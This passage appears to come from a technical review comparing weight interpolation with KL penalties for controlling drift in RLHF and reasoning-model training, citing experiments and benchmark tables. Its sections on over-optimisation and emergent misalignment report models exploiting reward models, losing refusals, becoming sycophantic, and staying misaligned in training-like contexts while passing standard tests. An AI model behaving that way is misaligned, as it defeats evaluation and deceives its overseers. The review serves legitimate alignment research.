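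The model from the third round also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, with its largest gain on GSM8K (66.8% against 55.6%). These results show that WARP produced a capable model, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about forgetting. The two models had different post-training, and the comparison leaves out the SFT checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much interpolation restored lost skills.

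### Averaging during training instead of after it

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) uses weight averaging during a single run. The developer keeps a moving average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, the developer replaces the policy's weights with this average, resets the average to the initial model, and continues training.

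Each reset is a form of interpolation, because the average starts at θ₀ and still contains some of it when the reset comes. The average returns to θ₀ after every reset, so later resets also pull the policy towards the original model. In WARP, each round instead interpolates towards its own starting point, which has already moved away from the SFT checkpoint.

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the usual test scores are insufficient and compare methods by how much reward they achieve for a given amount of drift. They tested Elastic Reset on three tasks:

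- a small translation benchmark in which the model translates through an intermediate language;
- a sentiment task using IMDB film reviews, as a medium-sized imitation of RLHF;
- a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B that answers technical questions.

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* reports the best results to date on the translation benchmark, better results than every baseline on the film reviews, and a chatbot that performed better and was better aligned. It also reports that the method reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of training steps, which makes the comparison fairer on compute than WARP's.

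These results suggest that weight averaging can partly replace the KL penalty, since Elastic Reset does not change the training objective. But the film-review task is a simple proxy for human preferences, and the largest model tested has only 7 billion parameters. A reset changes which answers the model later learns from, so unlike interpolation at the end of training, it can interrupt exploitation of the reward model during a run.

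### Penalties with better references

The WARP experiments use a fixed KL penalty as the baseline, which is no longer the strongest one available. Several newer methods keep a KL penalty but change its reference model or the algorithm that optimises it.

*Model Soup for Better RLHF* presents SALSA, which uses weight averaging to improve the KL penalty rather than as an alternative to it. SALSA averages the weights of two independently fine-tuned SFT models and uses the result as the reference for PPO. The paper argues that this reference is in a better position and lets the policy explore further without becoming unstable. It reports that SALSA consistently beat ordinary PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

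He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point to a conflict inside PPO. The KL penalty holds the policy near π₀, while another mechanism, called clipping, holds each update near the current policy π_t. As π_t moves away from π₀, fewer policies are close to both. The team replaces these separate restrictions with a weighted sum of two penalties:

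β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ].

They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty towards the geometric mixture of π₀ and π_t, with a weight of 1 − α on the current policy (0.9 when α = 0.1). Averaging logits after training gives the same kind of mixture, but here it serves as the reference during training.

To optimise this objective, their method DAR (Dual-regularized Advantage Regression) samples several answers to each prompt and compares the reward of each answer with their average. It then trains the model to imitate the answers, giving each one the weight

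(π₀ / π_t)^α · exp(A / β),

where A is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average. Good answers receive more weight, and answers that have become much more common since the start of training receive less. DAR also limits the largest weights, so that a few answers can't dominate an update.

If every step reached its exact optimum and the rewards kept the same scale, this reference would not create a new frontier. The policy would start at the optimum for β and approach the optimum for a fixed penalty of αβ, which is 0.005 when β = 0.05 and α = 0.1. The share of π₀ that remains in the reference keeps the drift finite, whereas a reference that always followed the policy would let it continue. Any advantage over a full sweep of fixed penalties must therefore come from more effective training.

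The advantage over standard methods was large in the team's experiments. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless replies, and a larger language model scored the answers during training. A different model then compared the trained models' answers with those of the initial model. The table gives the average win rate over three tasks and three training runs per method. RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that, like DAR, compare several answers to the same prompt.

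| Method | Qwen2-7B, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, judged by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.80% | 64.98% |
| RLOO | 83.52% | 76.65% |
| GRPO | 85.15% | 75.21% |
| DAR | 92.42% | 82.60% |

Much of DAR's lead over GRPO in the Qwen2-7B experiment came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.27% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.03%. On harmless replies, the two differed by only 0.34 points, which is within the variation between runs.

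The change of reference explains some of this improvement. When He and colleagues added the combined penalty to PPO without changing the rest of the algorithm, the win rate over the initial model on helpful replies rose from 80.87% to 90.37%. The new training method also contributed, since another version with the same combined penalty but ordinary reinforcement learning became unstable and its reward collapsed.

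He et al. also plotted reward against KL divergence for a range of β values, but the plot is difficult to use. For DAR, they measured the weighted sum of the two divergences, not the KL divergence from π₀ alone. If α is 0.1, a policy that is 50 nats from the initial model and 1 nat from the current one has a weighted sum of only 5.9 nats. If the other methods' values are ordinary KL divergences from π₀, the plot makes DAR's drift look much smaller than theirs. The win rates are stronger evidence, but they don't show how far the models drifted.

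In another of their tests, weakening the pull towards the initial model π₀ by lowering α improved the results and made the answers longer. At α = 0, which removed the pull entirely, the model began to exploit the reward. Its answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% had no proper ending. A small pull towards π₀ was enough to avoid this. Interpolating the α = 0 model with π₀ afterwards might also have fixed the problem, but their comparison did not include weight interpolation.

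### What a fair comparison needs

None of these experiments directly compares a sweep over η from an unpenalised run with a well-tuned series of penalised runs. That comparison would need at least one run with β = 0, with checkpoints saved often enough to include some from before the model collapses or its KL divergence grows very large. The developer would interpolate several of these checkpoints with the initial model, since the last one may be useless. Interpolating the penalised models as well would show whether the two controls work better together.

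The penalised runs should use β values close enough together to trace a curve, perhaps a factor of two or three apart, and each run should continue until its reward levels off. The developer should tune the learning rate for each run, since a rate that suits β = 0.1 may be too high for β = 0.001. The comparison should also include DAR or another recent method, because a win over fixed-reference PPO could be due more to PPO's weakness than to interpolation's strength.

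Both methods should use the same total amount of computation, including failed runs and the evaluation of interpolated models. The developer could give interpolation one very long run and divide the same number of steps among the penalised runs, since longer training helped LITI in the WARP experiments. Alternatively, the developer could merge several shorter runs before interpolating, but the comparison should then include merged penalised runs too. Otherwise, a gain from merging would look like a gain from interpolation.

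Both methods need to be run several times with different random seeds. Unpenalised training is especially likely to vary, because the model may find an exploit in one run but not in another. Lin and colleagues saw PPO collapse repeatedly when the penalty was too weak. Leaving out collapsed runs would make interpolation look more reliable than it is, so the results should include them.

The developer should also measure drift the same way for every model, computing KL divergence from the same initial model, on the same new prompts, with the same sampling settings. Reporting the divergence per token or per answer can change the comparison. At 0.2 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 20 nats and a 200-token answer has 40, so a method that makes answers longer looks worse per answer than per token. A reliable average needs many answers, because the log-ratio varies a lot between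 them and can even be negative.

The last requirement is a judge that had no part in training. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained small models for summarisation and dialogue with a new algorithm that optimises the same penalised objective as PPO. It did about as well as PPO on that objective and needed the same compute per update, but a language model acting as judge consistently preferred its answers. Two methods can therefore score equally on the training reward and still differ in quality. The developer should also choose η and β on one set of prompts and judge the chosen models on another, because the best result in a large sweep is partly due to luck.

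## Tests against an independent measure of quality or safety

The WARP experiments relied mostly on the reward model that had trained the policies, so they don't show whether interpolation undoes over-optimisation or only reduces it. Suppose the true reward rises to a peak during training and then falls. Interpolation undoes the over-optimisation if some model between θ₀ and θ₁ matches or exceeds that peak. If none does, the developer would have done better to keep an early checkpoint. In theory, interpolation shrinks good and bad changes alike, so only a measure that played no part in training can show which outcome occurred.

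### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges to score policies trained only against its smaller proxies. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model has flaws, so the design can't detect answers that it would score highly but that would annoy a person.

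With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The initial policy's score counts as zero. According to this formula, the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

Suppose a developer trains that far and then interpolates, and the interpolated models retrace the training curve. The best of them has about 14% of the final KL divergence. If KL divergence is proportional to η, as it nearly was in the WARP experiments, that model is at η = 0.14. If it is proportional to η², as theory predicts for small movements, the model is at η = 0.37. The proxy reward would not help the developer find this model, because the proxy score normally keeps falling as η decreases.

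Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and adding one improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the team did not know why. If the penalty is no better than early stopping, interpolation only has to beat early stopping to be the better control. The experiments did not test whether it does, because they did not include weight interpolation.

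The same formula describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and found that its error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation.

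### Interpolation between rounds of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used the gold-reward design to test interpolated weights, but only as a starting point for more training. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model first fine-tuned on example answers. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each experiment had four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model was used to label the better answer in each pair. The team then trained a new proxy and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They normally repeated each experiment with eight random seeds and measured gold scores on 2,000 new instructions.

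The experiment compared three starting points for each new round: the SFT model, the last policy, and a LITI point between the last policy and the weights from which its round had begun. All three fit one formula:

next start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · last policy.

Setting η = 0 restarts from the SFT model, and η = 1 continues from the last policy. At values in between, the next round keeps a share η of the last round's changes, including any exploits. The formula doesn't remove that share later, so further training has to.

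In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In later rounds, restarting from the SFT model worked best. It kept gold scores positive even at high KL divergence, because each new proxy had learned from more recent answers. Training each proxy on the preference data from all rounds so far gave the best results. Continuing from the last policy worked worst, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. LITI's average gold score improved steadily from round to round but did not catch up with restarting, and seeds that had strongly over-optimised did not recover with LITI.

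This is evidence that interpolation and more training together can fail to repair a badly over-optimised policy, but not that interpolation alone would fail. The policy at the start of the second round is the first-round policy interpolated with the SFT model, so its gold score before any further training would test interpolation alone. The paper does not discuss that score separately or report the value of η, and it presents the gold scores as curves rather than numbers. A smaller η might have worked better for the worst seeds, though η = 0 would remove the benefit of the earlier training along with any damage.

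The runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, so a drift of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02, and the runs were close to unpenalised. In the LITI runs, the penalty applied to drift from each round's starting point, so it did nothing to reverse earlier drift.

LITI improved considerably with the larger proxies. The team suggests that a policy trained on a better proxy over-optimises less and so gives interpolation a safer model to work with. It expects that LITI might match restarting if training continued for more rounds, but this is a hypothesis. (Averaging can also improve the proxy itself: Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models and delayed the fall in a separate control reward.)

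### Interpolation as a final correction in image models

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) ran a more direct test on a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. The paper fine-tuned the model with LoRA to score highly on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, then scored the results with PickScore, a reward model trained on a different set of such choices.

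The team compared three controls on this second score: interpolation (equivalent to multiplying the LoRA change by a constant below 1), earlier checkpoints, and separate models trained with KL penalties of different strengths. Interpolation was the most effective. It also limited the loss of variety and realism seen in pictures from models trained on a single reward model, and the team used η = 0.75 for this purpose in a model trained on a combination of rewards.

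This is close to the comparison missing for language models. A sweep over η from one run, apparently without a penalty, beat both early stopping and a series of penalised runs on a reward not used in training. But the KL penalty covered only the last step of image generation, which may have weakened it. Both reward models are also fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may share the same errors, and the evidence is a single plot for one pair of reward models.

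*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) studied the same two controls in more detail. Each strength of the KL penalty required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours, and the right strength differed widely between models. A strength of 10 worked well for the larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, but broke the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1.

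They also show that if training has reached a minimum and the loss around it is quadratic, the interpolated weights minimize the same loss plus a penalty on distance from θ₀. The penalty is larger for movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, and its strength α is related to the mixing coefficient by η = 1/(1 + α). The simple weight-distance penalty in the WiSE-FT experiments weighted every direction equally, so it had a different optimum.

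The assumption that training ends at a minimum is doubtful for a run without a penalty. Jena and colleagues themselves prove that the optimum for an unpenalised reward is a model that always produces the single highest-scoring picture for each prompt. A developer would normally stop long before reaching that optimum, at a point that is not a minimum of any objective.

They also tested a method that relies more on the initial model early in image generation and more on the tuned model later. They report a better balance of reward and variety than with ordinary interpolation or the KL penalty, which both restrain every step. The early steps decide the overall composition, and most of the variety is lost there, while the late steps add detail. They think this distinction matters less for language models, where every token is part of the final answer.

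### Lost refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interpolation restores them. The initial models were three released chat models that already refused harmful requests. The team fine-tuned them on reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use, with three random seeds for each. They interpolated at η from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety.

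They sent the models harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives part of their results, including the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI. Task scores range from 0 to 100, and the measure varies by task.

| Model and task | Task: initial | Task: tuned | Task: interpolated | Harm: initial | Harm: tuned | Harm: interpolated |
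|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 52.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

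In most of these cases, interpolation reduced the harm by a much larger share than the useful gain. For Llama's medical model, it removed 92% of the increase in harmful answers and kept all of the task improvement. The effect was weaker for Qwen's medical model, where it removed about 39% of the increase and kept 94% of the improvement. Interpolation lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and raised the task score in nine. It also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow precise instructions.

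Farn and colleagues also tried interpolating along an arc. For Llama's medical model, this gave a task score of 57.9 and a harm rate of 24.3%, compared with 57.4 and 4.1% for the straight line. When two weight vectors are nearly parallel, as an initial and a tuned model's usually are, the arc and the line almost coincide. The results therefore most likely differ because the best task score on the arc came at a larger η. If so, choosing η by task score alone could raise the score by half a point while producing about six times as many harmful answers.

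The comparison with other controls is weak. The team tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights, but not a KL penalty. LoRA adds its weights to the original ones, so shrinking the LoRA weights pulls the model towards θ₀. But at the learning rate in these experiments, even the strongest weight decay could shrink them by only about 2.5% in 500 steps. Yet Llama's AdvBench rate after reasoning training was 15.4% with weight decay and 4.3% without it. So harm rates probably vary a lot between nearly identical runs, and only the larger differences in the table are reliable.

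### Why harm can fall faster than the gain

One explanation is that refusals survive small changes to the weights and fail only after larger ones. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of aligned models and finds it using two methods of judging answers and a second set of harmful requests. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region in which random changes to the weights leave the rate of harmful answers below a chosen threshold. If a tuned model lies outside the basin, moderately reducing η may bring it back inside while preserving most of the new skill.

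*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guaranteed minimum level of safety after fine-tuning from safety scores measured with random noise added to the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 left the average safety score on AdvBench at 0.9 or higher. The guaranteed minimum depends on the distance between the tuned and initial weights. Interpolation multiplies this distance by η, so a smaller η always gives a stronger guarantee. However, the guarantee applies only to tuned weights with noise added to them, and fine-tuning can move the weights in a direction that damages refusals far more than random noise of the same size would.

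*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined the difference between base models and their aligned versions, looking for directions that affect safety separately from usefulness. The main directions in that difference strongly affected both usefulness and harm, so the experiments gave no sign that they were specific to safety. Without separate directions for the changes that weaken refusals, a developer cannot undo only those changes, so a favourable trade-off must depend on how strongly harm and usefulness each respond to η, which can differ from task to task.

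### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Fine-tuning on some narrow datasets causes harmful behavior on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give malicious advice on unrelated questions. There seems to be no published study that measures emergent misalignment across a range of η values, but experiments with other controls suggest what the results might be.

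*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty consistently reduced misalignment on general questions but also made the narrow task harder to learn. Only mixing in other training data consistently let the model learn the narrow task as well as it did without a defence, although adding more data could make answers less coherent.

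Interpolation and the KL penalty were tested on different kinds of task, so these results don't show that interpolation handles the trade-off better. Farn and colleagues used a harmless task, and the lost refusals were a side effect. In the misalignment experiments, the narrow task was itself bad behaviour, so the wanted and unwanted changes were much more alike. Interpolation might do no better than the penalty on the same data.

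Early stopping is a strong alternative to interpolation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Early stopping has an advantage because it can select a checkpoint from before the misalignment appeared, whereas interpolating between θ₀ and θ₁ retains a share of every change made in training. Interpolation would be most useful to a developer who has kept only the final weights.

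A good result on standard questions might also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training the model afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour. With all three, a model could behave well on standard tests but stay misaligned in contexts that resembled its training data or contained the added prompt.

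The study did not test interpolation, but the theory gives a reason to expect a similar result. Suppose averaging the weights also averages the log-odds of a bad answer, and the initial model gives bad answers 0.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, it gives them 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 99% of the time on questions that resemble the training data. At η = 0.5, the rate on ordinary questions falls to 1.6%, which a small test could miss, but the rate on questions that resemble the training data is still 24%. Developers who use interpolation to reduce misalignment should therefore choose η by testing on both kinds of questions.

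### When the initial model has the fault

Preference training is often meant to correct the initial model, and interpolation undoes part of the correction. Suppose an SFT model answers 30% of harmful requests and preference training reduces this to 1%. Under the same assumption about log-odds, the halfway model answers about 6%, six times as many as the tuned model. If fine-tuning had instead raised the rate from 1% to 30%, the halfway model would also answer about 6%, and interpolation would appear to improve safety.

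Farn and colleagues warn that interpolated models may inherit biases and unsafe behaviour from the initial model. Their results for Qwen's tool-use model may include a small example. Fine-tuning lowered its HEx-PHI rate from 9.1% to 8.1%, and interpolation raised it to 9.4%. But with 330 requests, that increase is about four answers per run, which could be chance.

Results were more encouraging for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reduced it by fine-tuning a small part of a model, and separately trained a copy of the model on mathematics. The team then averaged the two sets of weight changes and added the result to the original model, so each change was applied at half strength. Even so, the combined model did better on the sycophancy measures than the model trained only to reduce sycophancy, and it kept 67% of the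 improvement in mathematics. The mathematics training may have helped reduce sycophancy, though, so this isn't a clean test of interpolation with the initial model.

If neither the initial nor the tuned model is safe enough, a developer can merge the tuned model with a third one. *SafeMERGE* (2025) fine-tunes a separate copy on safety data and merges selected layers of the tuned model with it. On four language models, this gave a better balance of task performance and safety than the other defences tested. The safety-tuned copy can supply refusals that the initial model never had, but making it requires safety data and another training run.

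## Experiments with reasoning models trained with little or no KL penalty

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses questions that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. RLVR is now the main case of training without a KL penalty, so a substitute for the penalty would be most useful there. However, the interpolation experiments on reasoning models mostly average supervised checkpoints or two separately trained models, rather than an unpenalised model and its own starting point.

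### Why developers dropped the penalty

GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, compares several answers to the same question. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets out, GRPO originally included a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

Lambert says developers dropped the KL penalty because they wanted the models to learn more, and because a checker is much less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model, which makes the penalty less necessary. Without the penalty, developers also don't have to run a reference model during training.

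Removing the KL penalty can have little effect on accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compares GRPO with and without the penalty on five tests. Removing it raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% and average answer length from 763 to 779 tokens. When training included a second reward that was not directly tied to correctness, removing the penalty lowered accuracy. These differences may be partly noise, but they fit Lambert's view that the penalty matters less when the reward measures only correctness.

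In theory, a checkable reward should also need a weaker KL penalty. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy for a given β multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), before normalisation. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero and the correct answers keep their relative proportions. If the initial model was right 25% of the time, this perfect policy has a KL divergence from it of only −ln 0.25, or 1.4 nats. With a learned reward, the unpenalised optimum always gives the highest-scoring answer, which the initial model might almost never have written.

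Training without a KL penalty can be stable. Lambert shows a run with OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Ramé and colleagues' unpenalised run, which used a reward model, reached a KL divergence of 200 nats in about 1,000 steps.

For models that act as agents, developers now worry more about drift between the policy that generates the answers and the policy in training. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and the policy in training may have changed by then. The software that generates answers can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies differ too much. In his own team's recipe for terminal agents, training was stable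 below five turns and grew less stable beyond ten. Ignoring tokens with large differences makes each update more reliable but doesn't keep the model near θ₀, so interpolation could still reduce the total drift afterwards.

### How one attempt can improve while many get worse

Researchers often score reasoning models by pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability ρ on each attempt, then

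pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

The score for a test is the average over its questions. Pass@k matters when a developer can check several answers and keep a correct one. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, because a model cannot learn from correct answers it never samples.

Suppose a test has two questions, and the model solves each 40% of the time. Pass@1 is 40% and pass@8 is 98%. After training, the model solves the first question 95% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Pass@1 has risen to 48%, but pass@8 has fallen to 54%, because the model now has only an 8% chance of solving the second question at least once in eight attempts.

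If averaging the weights also averaged the log-odds of a correct answer, the halfway model would solve the two questions 78% and 8% of the time. Its pass@8 would recover to 73%, but its pass@1 would fall to 43%, so interpolation in this example only trades one measure for the other.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Interpolation did better in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, by Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. They estimated pass@k from 100 sampled answers to each test question. Pass@1 improved throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked well before the end.

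The team then averaged each later checkpoint with an early one at η = 0.5. The early checkpoint came from the end of the first pass through the data rather than from the initial model, so it had already learned to write solutions in the required style. With this averaging, both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising as supervised training continued. The team also swept η from 0.1 to 0.9 and found a range in which the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the averaged Gemma model also did 5–7% better when the team picked one answer from several by majority vote or with a reward model.

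Dang and colleagues repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for five passes on general reasoning data. Pass@k never fell in this run, but it began to improve more slowly. For the early checkpoint, they used the one from the third pass, which was even further from the initial model. Averaging again improved both measures. This result is less certain because the test set, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

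They attribute the decline in pass@k to the model's accuracy becoming more uneven across questions. At a given average accuracy, pass@k is highest if the model solves every question equally often. Fine-tuning moved the model towards solving each question either almost always or almost never. They prove an upper bound on pass@k that falls as this unevenness increases, but the bound can be loose. In the two-question example, it allows a pass@8 of 94% after training, while the true value is 54%.

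A simpler way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k, but none of them reached the pass@k of the final averaged model at any stage of training. At a temperature of 1.5, the last checkpoint solved questions more evenly but was less accurate on average, whereas averaging the weights improved both. A sampling method that excludes the least likely tokens did not prevent the loss of accuracy at high temperatures.

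Better sampling could in principle recover much more. In one comparison on GSM8K, the best ordinary sampling method had a pass@4 of 0.67. A method that tried the four most probable final answers once each would have reached 0.83. Computing those probabilities requires sampling many answers first, so this method is not a practical alternative to averaging.

The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from the last supervised checkpoint. Starting from the averaged model also beat starting from the early checkpoint with the best pass@4. These results support interpolating before reinforcement learning, but the experiments did not average the models from before and after GRPO or compare averaging with a KL penalty.

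### What interpolation cannot restore after a collapse

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of answers. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B further with PPO, pass@1 improved but pass@k could fall for larger k. They analyse a simple case in which a model chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE eventually settle on a single good answer. If chance makes one answer slightly more likely, the model samples it more often, and training reinforces it further. With a penalty, if REINFORCE converges, the good answers keep the proportions they had in the initial model.

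An invented example shows why averaging afterwards may not have the same effect. The initial model solves a problem by method A, B or C with probabilities 30%, 20% and 10%, and is wrong 40% of the time. Training without a KL penalty makes it rely almost entirely on A. The interpolated policy in the table is the geometric mixture of whole answers, the ideal case for interpolation.

| Policy | A | B | C | Wrong | KL (nats) |
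|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Unpenalised | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.05 |
| Interpolated, η = 0.5 | 79% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Penalised optimum, β ≈ 0.24 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 1% | 0.46 |

Interpolation brings back some of B and C, but also almost as many wrong answers, because the initial model often gave those too. The penalised optimum is more accurate, more varied and has drifted less. A penalty prevents the arbitrary preference for A from growing during training, whereas interpolation can only shrink it together with the preference for correct answers.

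### Interpolating between a concise and a long-reasoning model

Developers also average models to shorten reasoning, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi k1.5. The usual test case is Alibaba's Qwen3, which comes in an Instruct version that answers fairly directly and a Thinking version that reasons at length first. The weight on the Thinking model is η. Alibaba post-trained the two versions separately, so the Instruct model at η = 0 is not the Thinking model's initial model.

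Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and average answer length for the 4-billion-parameter pair in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. The last column gives the share of IFEval answers that contain the marker that ends the Thinking model's reasoning.

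| η | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | Marker present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% | 1,174 | 41.3% | 570 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% | 4,933 | 48.9% | 1,107 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% | 6,492 | 61.3% | 5,634 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% | 2,932 | 64.5% | 7,548 | 69.9% |
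| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% | 1,445 | 66.2% | 8,769 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% | 1,556 | 66.2% | 8,427 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% | 2,091 | 65.8% | 9,114 | 100% |

At η = 0.8, the merged model was as accurate as the Thinking model on all three tests and used 23% fewer tokens on AIME. *OckBench* (2025) reports a larger reduction in tokens for the same two models on its own benchmark, with slightly lower accuracy. At η = 0.6, the average answer shrank from 27,238 to 12,092 tokens and accuracy fell from 22.0% to 20.0%, while the Instruct model scored 13.5%.

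But between η = 0.2 and 0.5, the interpolated model's IFEval accuracy was lower than that of either original model. At 0.5 it was 16 points below the straight line between their accuracies, a clear barrier. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that limit the length of an answer. One of their examples suggests that wrong markers between the reasoning and the answer also contribute. The user asks for one of three fixed phrases and nothing else, and the model at η = 0.4 reasons at length, then writes the wrong marker before its answer. A program that looks for the usual marker would treat the reasoning as part of the reply. The problem disappears at η = 0.6, where almost every answer contains the right marker.

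This failure is hard to reconcile with what *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues, which is that because an Instruct and a Thinking model come from the same pre-trained model, any model interpolated between them has at most slightly higher loss than the worse of the two. Loss and instruction-following accuracy are different measures, but the IFEval results show that a developer cannot rely on a shared pre-trained model to guarantee usable behaviour.

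The larger Qwen3 pair, with 30 billion parameters, had a smaller dip. The interpolated model's IFEval accuracy fell to 78.8% at η = 0.6, compared with 83.4% and 87.2% for the two original models. Its best results came at a higher η. At η = 0.9, it scored 86.0% on AIME with 17,703 tokens, compared with 85.0% and 19,227 tokens for the Thinking model.

Wu and colleagues also averaged the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model with the pre-trained base model from which it was trained. At η = 0.8, AIME accuracy fell to 67.7%, almost 13 points below the Thinking model, and GPQA accuracy fell to 62.3%. This average also undoes part of the supervised fine-tuning, so it does not test interpolation with the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. Still, it shows that the good results with the Instruct model do not carry over to every earlier set of weights.

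Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, studied the same two pairs and were surprised that averaging worked. The distance between the Instruct and Thinking weights was 7.9% of the length of the Instruct weight vector for the smaller pair and 3.8% for the larger one, compared with about 0.6% in two successful merges from earlier work. None of their averaged models collapsed, but scores on a creative-writing test dipped at some values of η. Lan and colleagues attribute the dips mainly to mixed answer formats, a problem similar to the IFEval failure.

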